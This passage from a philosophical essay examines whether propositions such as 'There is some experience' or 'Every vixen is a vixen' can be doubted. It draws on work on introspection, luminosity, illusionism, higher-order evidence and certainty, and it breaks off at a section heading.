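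If the revelation thesis is true, nobody can have an apparent pain without a real one. To conclude that nobody can be wrong about her pain, we have to add that people always judge an experience to be the way it appears. To conclude that nobody can doubt it, we have to add that people can't refrain from judging.

### Beliefs that contain an experience

Some philosophers try to close the gap between an experience and the belief about it by making the experience part of the belief. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, develops this idea using Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has only ever seen black, white and grey. When she first sees a ripe tomato, she attends to the quality of her new experience and forms a concept of it, which Chalmers labels R. The quality itself fixes what R stands for,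 as if filling a slot in the concept. She then thinks, "This quality is R." Her belief can't be false, because R stands for whatever quality she is attending to. If her experience suddenly changes, the content of R changes with it, so the belief is never out of date.

"I am here" is also true whenever anyone thinks it, and the thinker learns almost nothing from it. Chalmers replies that Mary's belief is informative, since it rules out her having the kind of experience other people have when they look at grass. Terence Horgan and Uriah Kriegel defend a similar view, which they call Limited Phenomenal Infallibility. It covers a person's belief about a single experience while she is having it, if she thinks of the experience in terms of what it is like and sets everything else aside.

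These infallible beliefs are rare. Someone who thinks "I am in pain" usually applies a concept she already had, and Chalmers thinks she almost certainly can be wrong. Mary could even misapply R if she formed it by attending to the left half of her visual field and then applied it to the right half. She can also be wrong about whether one of her beliefs is of the infallible kind. No public word expresses R, because other people can identify the quality only through its connection with things like tomatoes or with Mary. The argument therefore supports at most one of the four reports, "There is some experience", which follows from "This quality is R".

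Chalmers argues that such beliefs can't be false, but people can still doubt them. Suppose Mary reads an article claiming that the mind takes a fraction of a second to form a concept, so that concepts of rapidly changing experiences always lag behind. She watches a flickering neon sign, forms the concept R, and isn't sure whether the quality she is attending to is still R. On Chalmers's account the article is mistaken, but Mary has considered the proposition and withheld assent. A defender could answer that she is comparing the present quality with a remembered one, and she could insist that she isn't. Chalmers himself allows that there might be people so confused about experience that they accept both beliefs like "This quality is R" and their negations.

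Chalmers explains Mary's ability by a relation he calls acquaintance, which connects every person with the qualities of their own experience. Frankish objects that nobody can think about, talk about or remember a quality without mentally representing it, and any process of representing can go wrong, so the certainty that acquaintance provides would never extend to a person's thoughts. Chalmers could reply by pointing to the slot, since an experience that is part of a belief doesn't have to be conveyed to it. *The Limited Phenomenal Infallibility thesis*, a 2025 paper, rejects an assumption behind this kind of view by arguing that there are no occurrent beliefs, meaning beliefs that happen at a particular time, as a twinge does. If every belief is a standing condition, like knowing your own address, it is hard to see how a passing experience could be part of one. A defender might appeal instead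 to judgements, which do seem to happen at particular times.

Goldstick (2023), in *Can a Thought's Whole Subject-Matter Be Itself?*, looks for a way to make "I am in pain" infallible too. For that, the belief and the pain would apparently have to be the same thing, and Goldstick answers that a belief can sometimes be a desire. This has some appeal if being in pain is partly a matter of wanting a sensation to stop. But someone can want a sensation to stop and still wonder whether it is a pain or a bad itch.

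### Mistakes about sensations

Christopher Hill and Derk Pereboom discuss a student whose future fraternity brothers blindfold him and threaten to slit his throat with a razor. They touch his skin with an icicle instead, and he thinks he feels pain. A moment later he notices that the sensation is only cold.

The student is mistaken, but he has no doubts. Suppose instead that his older brother has warned him about the icicle. He feels something sharp, isn't sure whether it hurts or is just very cold, and won't say either way. He understands the words "I am in pain", and he is attending to his throat as closely as anyone could. Norman Malcolm thought that the grammar of "pain" ruled out such doubt, but dentists must regularly see patients who are unsure whether they are in pain.

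Chalmers would say that if the student forms a new concept of his sensation, as Mary did, it will be a concept of cold and he will apply it correctly. His mistake is to classify the sensation under the old concept of pain. The belief that uses the new concept is then infallible, but the report "I am in pain" is not, since it uses the old one.

Hardly anyone now thinks introspection is infallible in general. Michaelian (2009), in *Reliabilism and Privileged Access*, writes that the strongest version of the view has no defenders left. But most critics assume that careful people get at least the broad outlines of their experience right. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, thinks even this is too optimistic.

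His best example is vision. Most people he asks say that they see a fairly wide area clearly at any one moment, perhaps a square foot of their desk. But people can make out fine detail only within one or two degrees of the point they are looking at, an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. In a test suggested by Daniel Dennett, you stare straight ahead and slowly move a playing card you haven't looked at from just outside your field of view towards the centre. You have to bring it very close to the centre before you can tell whether it is a jack or a queen.

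That is a fact about eyesight, and Schwitzgebel admits that experience might still be clear over a wide area, because the mind could fill in what the eyes miss. But when he asks people to attend to the parts of the scene they aren't looking at directly, most decide that the clear area is tiny and that they were wrong before. If they were right the first time, they are wrong now, after thinking about it more carefully.

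Experts also disagree about whether conscious thought has a feel of its own, in addition to any inner speech, mental pictures and feelings that go with it. After professional philosophers of mind spent a week on this and other topics at a 2002 summer seminar in Santa Cruz, 17 of them said that it does and 8 said that it doesn't. Unless their minds differ enormously, at least eight of them were wrong about their own experience of thinking.

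Schwitzgebel suspects that people trust their introspection because nobody ever corrects them. Even Kriegel, who defends infallibility for a narrow class of beliefs, has compared our grasp of our inner lives to the grasp that creatures with only a sense of smell would have of their surroundings. Schwitzgebel quotes the comparison in his *Reply to Kriegel, Smithies, and Spener*.

Schwitzgebel grants that it is hard to go badly wrong about a vivid pain, or about a bright colour in the centre of one's vision, though he thinks generalising from these cases "rigs the game". He also argues that the scenarios Descartes used to cast doubt on the senses cast doubt on reports of vivid experience too. In dreams people make absurd judgements without noticing, such as taking a seal for their sister. A dreamer who judges that he is having an experience of red may be just as badly wrong. An evil neurosurgeon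 might also cause the judgement while suppressing the experience.

Someone who took this seriously could look at a red light and decline to say that she was having an experience of red. She would probably find it harder to stay neutral about pain if she had a kidney stone. But that difficulty comes from how pain affects human beings, so it would make "I am in pain" at most psychologically indubitable, and only on such occasions.

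"It seems to me that I see a light" can look safer than the other reports because it is already hedged. We can retreat from "There is a light" to "There seems to be a light", but "There seems to seem to be a light" sounds like nonsense. Schwitzgebel replies that "seems" has two meanings. It can express an opinion, as in "The Democrats seem headed for defeat", which I can say without having any particular experience. It can also describe my visual experience, as when I say that one line in an optical illusion seems longer, even if I know that the lines are equal.

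"It seems to seem" can mean that I think my experience is a certain way, and I can be wrong or undecided about that. Someone who is shown a perfect cross and warned that the vertical line may look longer than the horizontal one may be unsure whether it does. In eye tests where people press a button whenever they see a faint dot of light, they are sometimes unsure whether they seemed to see one.

### A cold morning

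Timothy Williamson has a more general argument about what people can know of their own states, which concerns a property he calls luminosity. According to Hoffmann's *Infallible A Priori Self-Justifying Propositions*, a condition is luminous if, whenever it obtains, the person is in a position to know that it obtains. This differs from infallibility, which requires that the condition obtain whenever she believes it does.

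Williamson's example, which *Are We Luminous* describes, is a woman who wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so if she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. Her powers of discrimination are limited, and she can't detect any change from one millisecond to the next. The argument then goes like this:

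1. She feels cold at dawn.
2. Suppose that feeling cold is luminous. Then whenever she feels cold, she knows that she does.
3. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.
4. By lines 1 and 2, she knows at dawn that she feels cold. So by line 3 she feels cold a millisecond later, by line 2 she knows it then, by line 3 she feels cold a millisecond after that, and so on until noon.
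5. But at noon she doesn't feel cold.

If dawn is at six, line 4 takes 21.6 million steps. Lines 1 and 5 are part of the story, so the mistake is in either line 2 or line 3.

Williamson defends line 3 by saying that knowledge requires reliability. The woman's confidence that she feels cold hardly changes from one millisecond to the next. If she had stopped feeling cold by the second moment, she would still be almost as confident, and her confidence would be misplaced. A belief that comes so close to error isn't reliable enough to be knowledge. So he rejects line 2 and concludes that feeling cold isn't luminous. The argument looks like Unger's about losing one cell at a time, but it doesn't depend on the vagueness of "cold". Line 3 would still be plausible if we stipulated an exact boundary for "feeling cold".

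Hoffmann considers a reply that McGrew and others have made in defence of infallible beliefs. Instead of thinking "I feel cold", the woman could think "I feel like *that*", where "that" picks out her present feeling. The feeling is then part of the belief, which is true however confident she is. Hoffmann objects that this exempts some beliefs from the need to be reliable, and so allows people to know things by luck. But a belief that contains what makes it true doesn't seem to be true by luck. However, "I feel like *that*" leaves out whether the feeling is a feeling of cold. She would have to judge that separately, which is hard to do at ten in the morning.

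Williamson's argument implies that at some moment in the morning the woman feels cold and doesn't know it. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that she doubts that she feels cold, because people can fail to know something without doubting it. Suppose she answers "yes" without hesitation until two minutes past ten, and "no" after that. Although she is never in doubt, her last few yeses don't express knowledge, even if they are true, because she could easily have gone on saying yes for a little too long.

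Most people would be less decisive, and at around ten they would doubt whether they felt cold. We can see that by imagining the morning, without any theory of knowledge. The argument gives nobody a reason to hesitate at dawn, because it is compatible with the woman knowing then that she feels freezing.

Hoffmann extends the argument to "I am thinking", since a person's awareness of her own thinking might fade gradually. Experience as a whole could also fade this way when someone falls asleep. She may have a last moment of experience that she isn't in a position to know about. But she isn't doubting it either, because by then she has stopped considering the question.

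### Whether there is any experience at all

People who can't decide whether they feel a tickle or a pain are usually sure that they feel something. An idea in *Infallible Introspection* may explain why. Making a judgment plausibly involves being conscious in some way, so anyone who judges that she is conscious would be right. The same reasoning doesn't work for "I am conscious of being cold", because judging doesn't require feeling cold. You can judge that you are thinking about the cold, for example, without feeling cold.

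Schwitzgebel also concedes that "I'm conscious" may be infallible, though he thinks anyone satisfied with this must have modest ambitions for introspection. He considers this kind of infallibility easy to achieve, since a signaller who spells out "I'm holding two flags" in semaphore is right every time.

Illusionists reject even this concession. They think that phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, only seems to exist, so the judgement "I am conscious" doesn't involve it. Frankish compares consciousness with psychokinesis. Suppose some people appear to move objects with their minds. We could revise physics to include psychic forces, try to explain the movements by known forces such as electromagnetism, or conclude that it is a trick and try to find out how they do it. Frankish recommends the third approach for consciousness.

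Frankish denies that experiences have phenomenal properties, the felt qualities that many people think make it like something to taste coffee or have a headache. He accepts that people have sensory states, that these states affect what they think and do, and that people can notice them by introspection. But he thinks introspection gives a simplified and distorted view of these complicated states, and so misrepresents them as having simple inner feels. In everyday life he would keep talking about how experiences feel, just as someone who has seen *King Lear* can sensibly say that Lear's anguish was heart-breaking, although nobody on stage was in anguish.

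Peirce wanted doubters to have a positive reason, and Frankish has several for doubting that felt qualities exist. Felt qualities seem impossible to explain in physical terms, and things that resist explanation often turn out to be illusions. Even many philosophers who think that felt qualities aren't physical accept that we could explain everything people say about them without mentioning anything nonphysical. If we could explain all reports of UFOs without any UFOs, we would stop believing in UFOs. And no one can use introspection to check whether introspection is accurate.

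Most philosophers still find illusionism incredible. Kammerer defends it in *The illusion of conscious experience*, but he thinks illusionists have to explain why it seems so incredible. People easily accept that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal once they have measured them. Kammerer is also quite convinced that he has two hands, but he can easily imagine that he doesn't and is only hallucinating them. He can't clearly imagine that he seems to himself to be having an experience of red but isn't having one. The case of the student with the icicle doesn't help, since the student only misjudged his experience for a moment. In a real illusion of pain, everything would appear to him just as if he were in pain, but he wouldn't be.

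Kammerer traces the difficulty to the concepts people use in introspection. These belong to our naive theory of the mind and represent experiences as states we know in a special way. They make it hard to understand how an experience could seem to exist without existing, and this would be hard whether or not experiences exist.

Schwarz offers another explanation, that the mind works somewhat like an idealised agent that is absolutely certain of its own experiences. In *Certainty and our sense of acquaintance with experiences*, Kammerer doubts that people really hold such beliefs with certainty. He also argues, and Schwarz agrees, that certainty wouldn't explain why experiences seem directly present to us. On either account, human beings would find "There is some experience" hard to doubt because of how their minds work, and a thinker with a different kind of mind might doubt it easily.

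The best-known objection to illusionism is that the illusion would itself be an experience. If it seems to me that I am in pain, that seeming feels like something, so it is an experience. Frankish replies that the objector is using "seems" to describe an experience, whereas illusionists mean that the mind represents itself as being in pain. A representation of a feeling needn't involve any feeling, just as the word "loud" doesn't have to be loud. He agrees that explaining the illusion by real feelings at a higher level would be self-defeating. He also admits that illusionists face a major challenge in explaining how a brain could represent felt qualities if there have never been any.

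But if the objection succeeds, it shows only that illusionism is false or perhaps incoherent, and people can believe incoherent theories. Chalmers argues that illusionism must be false because it is obvious that we have experiences. Kammerer argues in *How can you be so sure?* (2022) that this premise lacks the support it needs, and *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers* (2024) gives another argument that Chalmers can't refute illusionism this way. Even if Chalmers is right, a philosopher can still doubt that we have experiences, however obvious it is to everyone else.

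### What illusionists doubt

A defender could accept that illusionists are sincere but say that they doubt the wrong proposition. Perhaps they have rejected a philosophers' theory of experience and left "There is some experience" alone. Whether that is so depends on which of three claims the sentence expresses:

- The functional claim is that I am in some sensory state, which I can notice and which affects what I think and do.
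- The ordinary claim is that it is like something to be me now, in the way that it is like something to have a toothache, whatever this turns out to consist in.
- The inflated claim is that I have an experience with a quality that is simple, private, impossible to describe, and known to me without any possibility of error.

Frankish accepts the functional claim and rejects the inflated one. Many philosophers who are certain that toothaches hurt also reject the inflated claim, so rejecting it alone would not amount to doubting that they hurt. Frankish calls the view that rejects only the inflated claim weak illusionism, and his own view goes further. He denies that there are any felt qualities, even modest ones that lack privacy and the other features in the inflated claim. He suspects that without those features, the ordinary claim could only be about what the functional claim already covers.

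The reaction of Frankish's critics is evidence that he doubts what they find undeniable. Galen Strawson has called illusionism crazy, and Philip Goff has called it incoherent. They would have no reason to react this way if illusionists accepted everything that ordinary people believe about their toothaches and rejected only a theory. So a defender of indubitability has to say either that illusionists deny something undeniable or that they deny something else.

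Illusionists also seem to understand the ordinary claim. They can consistently say "That hurts" or ask what a strange fruit tastes like. Frankish says that believing the theory doesn't remove the illusion, so illusionists remain strongly disposed to make all the usual judgements about their feelings, "and perhaps" still make them "at some level". They therefore know from their own case what other people find compelling. Like Boghossian's Vanna, they can find a claim compelling and still doubt it. Their doubt also affects their reasoning, since they reject any argument that uses felt qualities as a premise to show that the mind isn't physical.

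Chalmers could say that the test is whether an illusionist with a toothache can think "This quality is R" and withhold assent, because the English sentence is the wrong guise. On one theory that Frankish sketches, a concept like R combines an ability to recognise a certain sensory state with the idea that the state has a simple inner quality. The recognition works, but the idea is false, so R doesn't stand for anything. Similarly, "that kind of ectoplasm" doesn't stand for anything when a believer says it at a séance. An illusionist who accepts this theory won't assent to "This quality is R".

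If we remove the idea of a quality and leave only "This is happening", the illusionist will agree. But "This is happening" would also be true for a philosophical zombie, a creature physically just like a person but without any felt experience. It is a much weaker claim than the one Chalmers and other critics of illusionism want to keep.

So somebody doubts "There is some experience" in the sense that other people find undeniable. A defender of its indubitability might retreat to the claim that nobody can doubt it in the first few seconds after hitting their thumb with a hammer. That may be true of human beings, although Frankish thinks meditation or hypnotic suggestion may partly dispel the illusion.

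## Whether a possible doubt is a reason to be less certain

Ruth is certain that every vixen is a vixen. After reading about Peter and Stephen, she agrees that someone could understand this sentence and still doubt it. She has learned nothing new about foxes, and it isn't obvious that she should be any less certain.

She might think she should if she believed that what makes something certain is that nobody can doubt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's dilemma counts against that, since an inability to doubt adds nothing to good reasons and is only a fact about a person's psychology without them. (The entry suspects that Wittgenstein's "hinge" propositions, which people take for granted whenever they doubt anything, are beyond doubt only in the psychological way.)

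Hearing of Peter gives Ruth no new reason to be less certain that every vixen is a vixen. If her certainty rests on the six-line proof, she still has the proof, and it is no weaker because somebody could reject its last line. If her certainty rests only on her inability to think otherwise, it was poorly supported before she heard of Peter.

Ruth would lose a reason to believe the sentence only if she had believed it because she thought nobody who understood it could reject it. Hardly anyone believes that vixens are vixens for that reason. But some philosophers have used that idea to explain how people know logic, and they would need another explanation.

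### From somebody's doubt to Ruth's

People often slide from one of these claims to the next:

- Somebody could doubt that every vixen is a vixen.
- For all Ruth knows, she is a thinker who gets such things wrong.
- Ruth has a ground for doubting that every vixen is a vixen.

Nearly every proposition, true or false, has a possible person who doubts it, so the existence of a possible doubter is no evidence that the proposition is false. Some possible people doubt that the earth is round, and others would bet their lives that it is flat. If Peter's possible doubt counted against the vixen sentence, a possible fanatic's conviction that it is true should count in its favour.

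It also doesn't follow that Ruth may be mistaken herself. She could have fallen for Peter's conspiracy theory if her life had gone differently, but she knows she didn't, because she believes in foxes.

Stephen is more troubling because he could be right, and Ruth mistaken. But then her reason to worry is his argument about borderline ancestors, which would be just as good whoever made it. If she has considered the argument and thinks it is weak, she doesn't have to lower her confidence just because there could be someone who finds it strong.

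Unlike a merely possible doubt, an actual doubt can be a reason to be less certain. Vann McGee is an expert on conditionals, so the fact that he came to doubt modus ponens is some evidence about where careful thought on the subject leads. Titelbaum's *Rationality's Fixed Point* reports that most philosophers think people who disagree should move towards each other's opinions if they are equally rational and well informed. Titelbaum argues instead that whoever initially judged the evidence correctly should keep her opinion. Both views concern actual disagreement. If merely possible disagreement were a reason to be less certain, nobody could be confident of anything.

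Ruth may also be unsure whether the vixen sentence is indubitable, perhaps because she has read Boghossian and Williamson and can't decide between them. She would then be uncertain about what possible thinkers can do, but she could still be completely certain about vixens. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the related point that a person can be certain of something without being certain that she is certain of it.

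Ruth can admit that the sentence may be open to doubt, and even that she may come to doubt it, without already doubting it a little. Being able to doubt something isn't a way of doubting it, just as being able to sell a house isn't a way of selling it. On Moon's account, to have some doubt about the vixens she would have to believe that she might be wrong about them, and so far she believes only that somebody could refuse to agree with her.

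### Evidence about one's own reliability

Ruth would have a much better reason for doubt if she had evidence that her own thinking was unreliable. Roush (2017), in *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, gives the example of a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when someone points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. The doctor has learned nothing new about the patient, but she should probably become less confident and check her work. The source of such evidence also matters. If a known practical joker tells you with a smirk that he has slipped you a hallucinogenic drug, you can probably ignore him.

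Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, argues that such evidence can undermine confidence even in a truth of logic. In his example, you have coffee with your friend Jocko before proving a theorem and checking the proof several times. A trusted colleague then tells you that Jocko has been putting a drug in people's coffee. The drug makes 99 percent of people prone to errors in reasoning, and the other 1 percent are immune. The victims notice nothing except that their palms sweat, and yours are sweating. If we add that half of the victims' "theorems" are false, the chance that the drug has led you to accept a falsehood is 0.99 × 0.5, or 49.5 percent. So you should be only about half confident of the theorem, even if you are immune and your proof is perfect.

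A much weaker drug would be enough to affect Ruth. Suppose it harms only 1 person in 100, but makes those people misjudge even the simplest statements containing "every". When such a statement seems obviously true to them, it is false half the time. Ruth's friend tossed a coin to decide whether to give her the drug and won't tell her how the coin landed.

1. The chance that Ruth took the drug is 1/2.
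2. If she took it, the chance that it harmed her is 1/100.
3. If it harmed her, the chance that an "every" statement that seems obvious to her is false is 1/2.
4. So the chance that it has fooled her about a given statement is 1/2 × 1/100 × 1/2 = 1/400, or 0.0025.
5. So her credence that every vixen is a vixen should be no higher than 0.9975.

That is only a slight doubt, and Ruth would still say that every vixen is a vixen. But it ought to affect her bets. Christensen says he shouldn't bet his house against a nickel that one of his proofs is correct. If Ruth's house is worth $300,000, a bet like that on the vixen sentence would cost her $750 on average, for a chance to win five cents. She should refuse it if the chance of a mistake is greater than one in six million.

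If the drug harmed 99 people in 100, and Ruth knew that she had taken it, her credence would fall to 0.505 and she would have good reason to withhold assent. Peter and Stephen doubt the sentence because of their theories, and a critic can say that those theories show they have misunderstood "every". Ruth has no unusual theory, and the sentence seems as obvious to her as to anybody else. She withholds assent only because she has evidence that sentences like it now seem obvious to her when they are false. If she is being reasonable, then "Every vixen is a vixen" isn't even normatively indubitable, which Peter's example could not establish.

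(She does need some arithmetic and logic to work out how much to doubt, which is why this drug affects only statements containing "every". A drug that might have spoiled all her reasoning would also cast doubt on the calculation.)

### The conflict with the probability axioms

What Ruth has done violates the usual rules for credences. Under the axioms of probability, every logical truth has the value 1, and many philosophers think a rational person's credences obey these axioms. Adjusting her other credences wouldn't solve the problem, as an example adapted from Christensen shows. Suppose Ruth's credence that it will rain tomorrow is 0.4, and consider the sentence "Either some vixen is not a vixen, or it will rain tomorrow." The first half can't be true, so the whole sentence is logically equivalent to "It will rain tomorrow" and should also get 0.4. But the two halves can't both be true,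 so under the axioms her credence in the whole sentence must also equal the sum of her credences in the halves, which is 0.0025 + 0.4 = 0.4025.

Roush describes a similar difficulty that doesn't involve logical truths. Suppose the tired doctor is more than 99 percent confident of her diagnosis and knows that she is. She also thinks there is more than a 5 percent chance that her confidence is badly misplaced, meaning that she is this confident of something false or has almost no confidence in something true. Because she knows she is highly confident, her confidence can be badly misplaced only if the diagnosis is false. So she should be less than 95 percent confident of it, which contradicts the assumption that she is more than 99 percent confident.

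One possible solution is for the doctor to lower her confidence and attribute the unreliability only to the person she was a moment ago. Roush objects that she then has no reason to change her present opinion. But her present opinion is the one she formed a moment ago, so a fault in how she formed it seems a good reason to change it.

Ruth might try to recover her certainty by arguing that every vixen is a vixen, so anyone who believes this believes something true, and so the drug hasn't fooled her about it. Christensen replies that people whom the drug has fooled could argue the same way for the falsehoods they accept. He grants that someone with a correct proof really is in a different position from them, but he thinks it would still be irrational for her to ignore her evidence that she has made a mistake.

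Christensen argues that even a person who had never made an error in reasoning could not be certain that she never would. As long as such mistakes are possible, he doesn't see how she can be certain that she hasn't made one. He calls this kind of doubt "so to speak, metaphysical", and he applies it even to "Everything is self-identical", because a drug or a demon might make a falsehood seem just as clear.

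This is the closest anyone comes to arguing that a mere possibility should make us less certain, but the possibility is that *I* am mistaken, so imaginary people like Peter are irrelevant to it. The possibility is also an odd one, because if every vixen must be a vixen, Ruth could not believe it and be wrong. But something else, which is false, could seem equally obvious to her, and that matters if her only reason for believing the sentence is that it seems obvious.

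Descartes thought that a doubt about his own mind could extend to simple mathematical truths only when he wasn't attending to them. Christensen thinks it can do so even while we are attending to them, since a drug could produce the feeling of seeing clearly.

### Whether ideal reasoners stay certain

One response is that Ruth's lowered credence is a concession to human weakness. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, argues that a perfectly rational person would be certain of every logical truth. Someone can be perfectly rational while a demon deceives her senses, but not if the demon makes contradictions seem true to her and she believes them.

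On this account, the reason for believing a logical truth is the logical fact itself, so everyone has a conclusive reason to believe it. But having a reason is different from believing something for that reason. If I guess that a theorem is true and happen to be right, I have a conclusive reason to believe it, but I don't believe it for that reason. Smithies thinks the evidence about the drug leaves Ruth's reason as strong as before but stops her from using it, because her way of judging "every" statements isn't sensitive enough to whether they are true. By ideal standards she should be certain and take the bet for the nickel, but by ordinary standards, which allow for human limitations, she should turn it down.

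A perfect reasoner wouldn't face this obstacle. If someone told her that she had taken the drug, she would conclude that her reasoning had probably been bad but that the theorem was still certain. Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, objects that she would then have to believe she had reached the truth by luck, which seems irrational. He also finds it implausible that ordinary people have a conclusive reason that they couldn't use even in principle. Schwarz defends the perfect reasoner differently, arguing that she doesn't learn logical truths by reasoning because she already knows whatever follows from what she knows. A doubt about her reasoning therefore wouldn't affect her certainty.

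Schwarz may be right about perfect reasoners, but that is little help to people who have to work things out. Smithies' account does cover ordinary people, and he thinks the case for it extends beyond logic to other things that people can know without observation. If it extends to mathematics, it has the strange consequence that everybody had a conclusive reason to believe Fermat's last theorem centuries before Wiles proved it. In that case, a "conclusive reason" can't be what people looking for an indubitable foundation wanted, which was something they could recognise and use.

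Titelbaum defends certainty by pointing out that giving it up can mean breaking a plausible rule. If one statement entails another, we should be at least as confident of the second as of the first. For example, it seems irrational to be more confident that the Yankees will win the World Series than that they will play in it. But in standard logic every statement entails every logical truth. So if Ruth's credence is 0.9975 that every vixen is a vixen and 0.999 that she is sitting down, she has broken the rule. The rule is hard to give up, but it is most appealing when we are sure which statements entail which, and Ruth's drug has made her less sure of that.

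Titelbaum's main thesis is that mistakes about what rationality requires are failures of rationality. He argues from the premise that akrasia, which is roughly holding an attitude that you yourself regard as irrational, is irrational. Christensen says in a later paper, *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty*, that there are good reasons to doubt principles that forbid akrasia. If Titelbaum's thesis is right and obvious logical truths deserve certainty, nobody could rationally come to believe that they don't. But the thesis forbids only false beliefs about rationality, so someone who suspends judgment on the question doesn't violate it. Titelbaum suggests in a footnote that Descartes' cogito could be read, with a good deal of reinterpretation, as an argument that it is irrational to believe that you don't exist. That argument wouldn't rule out merely withholding assent either.

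Christensen concludes that rational people may have to break the probability axioms. He thinks people ought to respect logic, follow their evidence, and make their beliefs fit what they think about their own reliability, but people with limited information seem unable to do all three at once. If Ruth is certain of the sentence, she ignores the chance that she has made a mistake, and if she isn't, she fails to respect logic. He calls this Murphy's Law for epistemology, because if something *may* have gone wrong with a belief, then something has. He still thinks obeying the axioms is an ideal, but one that people have to balance against others, as scientists balance simplicity against fit with the data. In *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic*, Knoks suggests that Christensen's view can be understood as giving up the usual assumption that the requirements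 of rationality are strict. Skipper goes further than Christensen and concludes that even ideal rationality doesn't require certainty about logic.

Christensen and Smithies would both advise Ruth to turn down the bet. They disagree about whether a perfect reasoner with the same evidence would turn it down too. If Smithies is right, a logical truth is normatively indubitable for a perfect reasoner, though not for the rest of us by ordinary standards. Neither view depends on whether Peter is possible.

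### Whether knowledge needs certainty

Ruth's credence of 0.9975 would matter much more if it meant that she no longer knew that every vixen is a vixen. Peter Unger's book *Ignorance* (1975) leads to that conclusion. As Moon explains in an overview of certainty for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, Unger compared "certain" with "flat". A flat surface has no bumps, so nothing could be flatter. But almost any surface looks bumpy under a powerful microscope, so almost nothing is flat. Similarly, a person who is certain of something has no doubt about it, so nobody could be more certain of anything. To be certain that there are automobiles, people would have to be as sure of it as anyone could be of his own existence. Unger thought that knowledge requires certainty and that people are almost never certain, so we know almost nothing.

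Even on this strict view, a doubt destroys Ruth's knowledge only if it is her own. The coin toss destroys that knowledge, but reading about Peter does so only if it makes her doubt.

Most objections to Unger dispute whether knowledge requires certainty. Beddor, in *New Work for Certainty*, points out that "What can we know for certain?" is a stronger question than "What can we know?", and that the same distinction exists in Italian, Romanian, Indonesian, Malayalam, Korean and Japanese. If knowledge already included certainty, "for certain" would add nothing. Beddor also uses Colin Radford's example of a nervous examinee who fumbles through an oral exam in history but gets every answer right. The examiner might well say that he knew the answers all along, but not that he was certain of them. Some philosophers deny that the examinee knows the answers, because he thinks he is guessing. Ruth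 is a better example, since she believes that every vixen is a vixen and has the proof. If knowledge doesn't need certainty, a slight doubt about her reliability is compatible with her knowing it.

Beddor also thinks that certainty is much more common than Unger supposed, because the standard varies with the context. A television aerial counts as straight if it has no noticeable bend, but a satellite's antenna with a microscopic dent might not. Similarly, it's certain that Marseille is in France if that is so in every possibility worth taking seriously in the conversation. Once somebody raises the possibility of an elaborate geographic hoax, there are more possibilities to consider, and "It's certain that Marseille is in France" may no longer be true.

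It might seem that telling Peter's story in a seminar would make the vixen sentence uncertain in the same way. But the story of the hoax introduces a possibility in which Marseille isn't in France, whereas Peter's story introduces only a possibility in which somebody doubts that every vixen is a vixen. Every vixen in the story is still a vixen. To make the sentence uncertain on Beddor's account, the seminar would have to take seriously that Peter or Stephen might be *right*. (In its simplest form, the account makes every logical truth certain automatically, because it is true in every possibility, including those in the seminar. Beddor acknowledges this as a familiar problem.)

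The Stanford Encyclopedia asks whether certainty that lasts only until somebody mentions a hoax is really certainty. Descartes wanted a belief that would be immune from doubt whatever anybody said next, whereas certainty in Beddor's sense is closer to being sure enough for present purposes.

Certainty may matter for assertion even if it doesn't for knowledge. "Dogs bark, but I'm not certain that they do" sounds wrong, and some philosophers conclude that people should assert only what is certain. Timothy Williamson thinks that knowledge is enough. He finds "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" even worse, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports experiments by John Turri in which ordinary people judged assertions by whether the speaker knew them to be true. If Williamson is right, Ruth can go on asserting that every vixen is a vixen after the coin toss. If assertion requires certainty, and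 the standard for certainty is strict, she should say only that this is very probably true.

Ruth would find that hard to accept. Moon sets out a proposal, based partly on Beddor's work, that something might be true for a person if it is compatible with what is certain for her. If it isn't certain for Ruth that every vixen is a vixen, she ought to be willing to say, "Some vixen might not be a vixen." She has at least some excuse for saying this after the coin toss, but none if she has only read about Peter.

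## Whether everything can be doubted, one claim at a time or all at once

Peter, Stephen, the poliselfist and the illusionist doubt very different things, but philosophers can construct all four in the same way. They take a proposition that seems impossible to doubt, find a coherent theory on which it isn't true, and describe a competent thinker who believes the theory. If this method works for every proposition, then no proposition is metaphysically indubitable.

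The recipe works for a given proposition only if such a theory exists, someone who believes it can still grasp the proposition, and such a person could really exist.

### Finding a theory

Whether there is always a suitable theory depends on what "coherent" means. If it means free of contradiction by the standards of ordinary logic, then no coherent theory makes a truth of ordinary logic untrue, and the recipe fails for all such truths. But that standard is too strict, because Stephen's theory of vagueness fails it and he believes the theory anyway. He only needs a theory whose own rules don't let him infer everything from it.

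By this looser standard, it is easy to find theories that let someone withhold assent from truths of logic. No such sentence is true on Kleene's tables just because of its form, so anyone who uses them can withhold assent from it if she has reason to think that its simplest parts are neither true nor false. Take "If there are any prime numbers, every prime number is a prime number", which neither Peter nor Stephen had any trouble accepting. Suppose Hilda, a mathematician who uses Kleene's tables, thinks that arithmetic is a game played with symbols and that sentences about numbers are neither true nor false. She gives 1/2 to "There are prime numbers" and 1/2 to "Every prime number is a prime number", so the whole sentence gets max(1 − 1/2, 1/2), which is 1/2. She might write it on the blackboard as a legal move in the game, but she doesn't think it is true.

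Doubting other candidates requires other theories. One candidate is "There is at least one proposition." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson emphatically rejected the proposition as an explanatory concept. He held that truth belongs to sentences or statements. A follower of his might well conclude that there are no propositions.

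A doubter doesn't always need a theory. Ruth would have withheld assent from the vixen sentence if she had known she had taken the stronger drug, and she could get similar evidence about her judgement on any other subject, provided she still trusted enough of her thinking to understand the evidence. People also believe incoherent theories without noticing the incoherence, as Frege did. Coherence matters mostly because a coherent theory is good evidence that the person who believes it understands what she is doubting.

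### Finding a believer

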